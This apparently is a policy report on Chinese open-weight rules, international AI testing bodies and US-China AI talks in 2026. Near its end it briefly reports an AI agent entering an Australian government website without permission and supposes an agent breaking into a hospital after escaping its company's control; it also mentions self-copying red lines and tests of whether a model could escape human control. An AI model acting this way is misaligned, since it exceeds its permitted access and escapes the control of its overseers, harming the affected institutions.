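Whether such delays happen may depend mostly on the Chinese government, because Chinese companies publish so many of the best open models. The government has good reasons to let them keep publishing. Open release makes Chinese technology popular abroad and encourages chipmakers in China to design for it. Chinese legal scholars also worry about dependence on foreign models, much as the Japanese government does. They point out that the owner of a closed model can cut off its users at any time.

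Some Chinese experts now want different rules for different models. At a discussion that China's Supreme People's Court organised in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- **Basic technology:** developers could release it after filing it with a regulator.
- **Frontier technology:** it would have to pass a security assessment and would face export controls.
- **Technology central to national security:** developers would generally have to keep it closed.

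Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the condition about computer flaws would apply to Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and most other strong coding models.

China's government has started to discuss limits too. The commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to talk about restricting their most advanced models, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Cheung and Wang think China is moving towards tiers, while Webster thinks officials haven't yet decided how to balance openness with control. Webster's view fits the evidence better for now, since none of these proposals had become law by August 2026 and companies kept publishing strong models.

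An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. The hardware can cost millions of dollars to buy, but an attacker can rent it. The British testers estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

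Webster expects Beijing to act only if the security risks clearly outweigh the benefits. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model might persuade it, as might a laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen. Officials may also feel they can wait, because Chinese models trail American ones by about six months and any new danger should appear in the United States first. Waiting is reasonable for risks that show up quickly in tests, but less so for models whose weights are already public, because a danger might appear only after better tools make an old model more capable.

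In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, which would be a step towards Chen's second tier. The ban's effect on open models would depend on whether publishing weights on a website counts as exporting them, which is unclear. If it doesn't, a company could be barred from selling a tool abroad but still be free to publish the underlying model.

Stricter Chinese rules would also affect countries that have built on Chinese models. Singapore and the UAE could keep the versions of Qwen they already have, so they would be better off than Fable 5's users were in June. But they would get no further open releases, and would have to find and fix faults in an ageing model themselves.

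## What does wider research capacity change for international agreements?

A Chinese limit on open weights would apply only to Chinese companies, just as the American order of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic. Limiting companies in both countries would require an agreement between governments, and someone would have to check that the companies complied. Skilled testers in many countries would make such an agreement easier to write and enforce, provided it covered models the testers could access.

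### Why more testers could help

Suppose governments wanted to agree that nobody should publish the weights of a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. They would first need to agree on some facts, such as whether any model can do this yet. If all the evidence came from the US centre, Chinese officials could dismiss it as an excuse to hold Chinese companies back. Governments would also need a way to check new models for the ability. If one government accused another country's developer of breaking the rule, the other governments would have to tell a sound test from a faulty or dishonest one.

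Advocates of wider research capacity argue that technical bodies in many countries can help with all of this. Their argument is persuasive on questions of fact. According to the UN, governments are making major decisions about AI using conflicting evidence that doesn't necessarily reflect local conditions. Officials also usually believe their own experts sooner than a rival country's.

How much wider research capacity helps with checking compliance depends largely on what the agreement limits. Any competent institute can download an open-weight model and test it, so a breach of a rule about published weights would be fairly easy to detect, although by then nobody could withdraw the weights. Testers could check a rule about closed models only if developers gave them access. A promise to slow down training would be harder still to check, because the evidence is inside data centres and company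 records. Someone would have to inspect these or track the chips, and skill at testing finished models is little help with that.

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so the two governments could make the most important agreements by themselves. Other countries would still matter as observers that neither government controls. They would also matter if a developer tried to escape a limit by moving somewhere with plenty of chips, such as Abu Dhabi.

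### What could go wrong

Most institutes have very little authority. The UK AISI lost its early access to American models in September 2026 at the White House's request, and Japan's institute can't order a company to hand over anything. An international agreement could grant access directly. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, for example, can visit a country's nuclear sites because that country has signed an agreement allowing it. Governments can lift a restriction in a day but need years to train people who can use the access, so it makes sense to train them first. However, the US government is unlikely to open unreleased models to a rival's inspectors soon, given that it kept them from a close ally in September.

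More testing bodies could also mean more incompatible standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt China's open models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (quoted by Cheung and Wang). The United States is organising its own allies, and in November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine of them on securing the AI supply chain against China, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). But using technology to carry rules should work best on countries that can't test models themselves. A ministry with its own testers could use the free model without accepting the rules. Testers also borrow each other's tools whatever their governments think, as Shanghai AI Lab did with the UK AISI's software.

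Then there is duplication. Testers are scarce, and three institutes that run the same test could have examined three different risks instead. Whether the repetition is a waste depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose one institute has a 60% chance of noticing that a model has a dangerous ability. If three institutes test it and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is:

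0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%

If three testers work independently and each has a 60% chance of noticing an ability in a model, at least one will notice it 93.6% of the time. If all three use the same software with the same wrong setting, they will fail together and the chance stays at 60%. An agreement should therefore encourage testers to share their results, but not always their methods.

More institutes also means more false alarms. If each institute wrongly reports a danger 5% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three will raise a false alarm. Requiring two of them to agree would cut that to below 1%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a real danger to about 65%, hardly better than a single institute's chance. A sensible agreement would treat one alarming result as a reason for a joint retest rather than as proof of a breach.

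Secrecy is the hardest problem, because a detailed test of hacking ability can reveal what a country's own hackers know. Partly for this reason, a June 2026 executive order has US security agencies keep their benchmark for dangerous hacking ability classified. Access to AI systems is just as sensitive. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't judge a system's safety without examining it, but officials in Washington can take this as a request for American technology, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US and Chinese governments' AI bureaucracies.

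Some cooperation doesn't require sharing either kind of secret. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can gain from working with China on safety without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Weapons risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants terrorists to learn how to make a pathogen. There is also a partial precedent for sharing methods while protecting secrets. America's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but the agency and Anthropic are sharing with other developers the method behind a filter they built together. The precedent is only partial because sharing the method with American companies is much easier than sharing it with Beijing.

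### What experts can agree on

Scientists from rival countries already agree on a good deal. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international bodies, including China, nominated advisers. Bengio and the other writers had the final say over the text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The AI report's writers could therefore work faster and more frankly, but no government has committed to their findings.

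The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for topics on which even competitors would gain by working together. The participants agreed on which questions to study, which is easier than agreeing on the answers, but the document could still help a new institute decide where to begin.

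The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists, have come closer to policy. Asia Society notes that Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, have signed their statements on red lines. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab later drew the red line for self-copying in different places, and so reached opposite conclusions about whether models had crossed it. There was no agreed test. Technical institutes could develop one, and until they do, a treaty with the same wording would be almost useless.

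Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) explains that mutual interest, not mutual trust, has sustained the long-running dialogue between Tsinghua University and Brookings, a Washington think tank. Participants can try out ideas before their governments have a position, but they can't commit anyone to them. When Concordia AI visited the United States in autumn 2026, American researchers wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the United States did the same. Concordia can describe opinion in Beijing, but only the Chinese government can answer that question.

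### Three global projects without testers

China has started its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. WAICO had 38 members by November, when China became the first country to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

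WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to build members' AI abilities, match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and support the UN. It promises to promote safe AI, but no technical staff or plans to test models are publicly known. SESEC observes that most members have limited technical capacity, and wonders whether they will end up adopting Chinese standards. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, except that WAICO offers access to models instead of loans.

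WAICO's membership doesn't split the world neatly into rival blocs. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network, and its institute has written tasks for the Network's joint tests. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia are also in WAICO, and all have reasons to stay on good terms with both sides. WAICO's council can set up working groups, so Kenya could propose one on evaluation and bring the Network's methods to it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table", though a seat is of limited use to a government that can't assess what the others propose.

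The UN has its own scientific panel on AI and a new forum for all its members, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. It presented its first findings at the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The panel warned that safeguards weren't keeping up with AI's growing abilities, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations.

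The panel reviews other people's research. Its secretariat, which draws on staff from several UN agencies, provides support but doesn't direct the science, and the UN can't veto the findings. The panel won't set rules or cover military uses of AI. It can give small countries the same summary of the evidence as large ones, but it has no laboratory in which to find errors in published tests. The United States doesn't fully support the project. According to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*, it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Countries usually do this when they don't want to join a consensus.

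| Body | Members | Technical staff | Tests models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the European Commission, without China | Its members' own testers | Yes, jointly |
| WAICO | 38 countries by November 2026, without the United States | None known | No known plans |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | The experts, with a secretariat for support | No, it reviews research |
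| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | None of its own | No |

Only one of these tests models. It has no Chinese member, and it dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The new name may make Chinese participation easier, since measurement is less political than safety, but no invitation has followed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks didn't continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran them without the bodies that understood or had authority over frontier models.

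Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Quartz (2026) reported that in July China was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political discussions. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the Treasury would lead the American side.

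During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the White House's account closely. That was progress, since in May only Beijing had formally announced a dialogue. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

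The next round was due by November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Their public statements about AI were brief:

- Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
- China's official account had one line about the AI talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes it as calling for better communication and for AI to stay "always under human control".
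- Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The line from the Chinese account doesn't mention the military, so the most specific of these agreements rests on one American official's description. Thorbecke calls the agreement the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. It also gives safety institutes no role, because testing a model can't show whether an army keeps a human involved. The army can remove the human after the test without changing the model.

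It is unclear whether technical officials met in Shenzhen. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who would answer the call?

Neither government has a single body that can test a frontier model, judge its danger to national security and negotiate about it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

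| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The US centre, and the nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and a few others |
| Judging security risks | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office, among others | Ministries of state security and public security |
| Controlling release | No settled owner, as early testing is voluntary | The Cyberspace Administration (CAC), for public services |
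| Talking to the other side | The Treasury, with the State Department | Foreign ministry, with the commerce ministry on trade |

The US centre knows most about testing, but it can't block a release and has little political protection. The White House pushed out its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The centre still published its Kimi K3 results with the UK AISI in July, so the pause was short or had exceptions. The June executive order gave security agencies the lead on classified hacking tests, for which developers may offer up to 30 days' early access. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has few people who work on AI.

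In China, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but its review barely covers the most dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Lab tests for those but has no authority to negotiate. China's foreign ministry negotiates, but it lacks the rank to direct other ministries and relies on outside experts for technical advice. CnAISDA, which represents China among safety institutes, is a coalition that doesn't test models itself. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member that does, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for the US centre.

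China and the United States may want different things from their AI talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that in 2024 China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China had not set out a clear public agenda for the renewed talks, so the Americans were proposing many of the topics.

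As one remedy, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. They would limit the talks to shared technical problems such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This narrow scope is realistic, but leaving out open-source policy would exclude the risk that worries many other countries most, since nobody can recall published weights.

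Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate its testing in fewer institutions with real power. This is a good argument for starting the talks before both sides are ready, because repeated American requests to speak to China's testers would give Beijing a reason to decide which institutions should do the testing.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, his office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 has an advantage over the Network and WAICO because it includes both the United States and China. India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the EU are also members. Singapore and the UAE aren't, though Britain could invite them.

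The promise of independent checks would depend most on research capacity. A G20 country without testers would have to rely on another country's institute or on the developers. Britain is well placed to help, but the UK AISI has no legal right to see a model. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Because the G20 works by consensus, Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest any compact will be voluntary and fairly general.

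A modest agreement could still be useful. Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore, argued in September that countries don't have to regulate AI in the same way to agree on how to evaluate it, when extra safeguards should start, and how to report incidents. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Singapore and more than 20 other countries had just backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Many governments therefore seem willing to control these models, but few have a frontier developer in their country.

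### Three ways to share the work

| Proposal | What it requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting each other's test results | Common methods, full logs and people who can audit a foreign laboratory | Britain and the United States; Japan for some hacking tests; some Chinese laboratories, though without agreed audits; the EU has legal powers but few testers |
| Joint tests in a neutral country | Skilled testers, computing power, and access to closed models from both sides | Nobody has all of it; Singapore has the most experience of leading joint tests |
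| Shared incident reports | A duty on companies to report, people who can read technical logs, and an office that is always open | The EU has the duty and some investigators; the United States and China have a channel without known procedures |

Governments already accept each other's safety data on chemicals. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done so since 1981 if the laboratory followed common guidelines and passed government inspections. Countries outside the OECD can join the system, and India and Singapore have. For AI, the Network's advice to testers is a start on common guidelines, but it excludes tests of safeguards, and nobody inspects the laboratories. A developer can also change an online model overnight after a test, whereas a chemical stays the same.

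Formal recognition of another country's evaluations saves a company work only where the law requires a test. The EU and China both have compulsory rules, but they cover such different risks that neither could accept the other's approval. Zhou Bowen's proposal for cross-border recognition would be more practical for narrow tests of ability, such as whether a model can write working attack code. Politics matters less for those tests because software can grade them.

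There are also more Chinese test results to recognise than a few months ago. Thorbecke reports that Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model included outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, and that DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. A foreign institute would still need the test logs before accepting either result.

A country that neither the United States nor China controls could act as a neutral tester, evaluating models from both and publishing the results. Singapore is the natural candidate, since it works with both sides and led most of the Network's joint tests. Those tests focused more on safeguards and agents' behaviour than on dangerous abilities, so its institute would need to hire specialists in hacking and biology. India has the computing power and belongs to neither the Network nor WAICO, but it has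 hardly any testers. The UAE could afford both computing power and testers, but its chips come from the United States on conditions set by the US government, which weakens its claim to neutrality.

A neutral tester would also have unequal access to Chinese and American models. It could download Kimi K3 without asking for permission, but it would need the developer's consent, and perhaps the White House's, to examine an unreleased American model. Its first reports would therefore reveal far more about Chinese models than American ones, and Beijing would soon doubt the tester's neutrality. It may be best to start with models already on sale in both countries, which would require only an ordinary customer account and the published weights.

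**Reporting incidents** looks like the most achievable of the three, because a government can report an accident without revealing how its best model works. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information, set rules for notifying each other, and review incidents. They base the proposal on an agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, describes a similar mechanism that would be formal but light.

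International agreements need to include countries other than the US and China. One of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health statistics website without permission. Australia would have learned nothing about it through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

Suppose the agent had instead broken into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably suspect the American government. American officials could quickly send a message explaining that a company had lost control of a model and describing how to recognise the agent's activity and block it. To check the explanation, Beijing would need people who could compare the company's logs with the hospital's, and China's cybersecurity emergency team or Shanghai AI Lab could probably supply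 them. American officials would need to get the facts from the company within hours, and it isn't clear which agency would ask for them or who would send the message.
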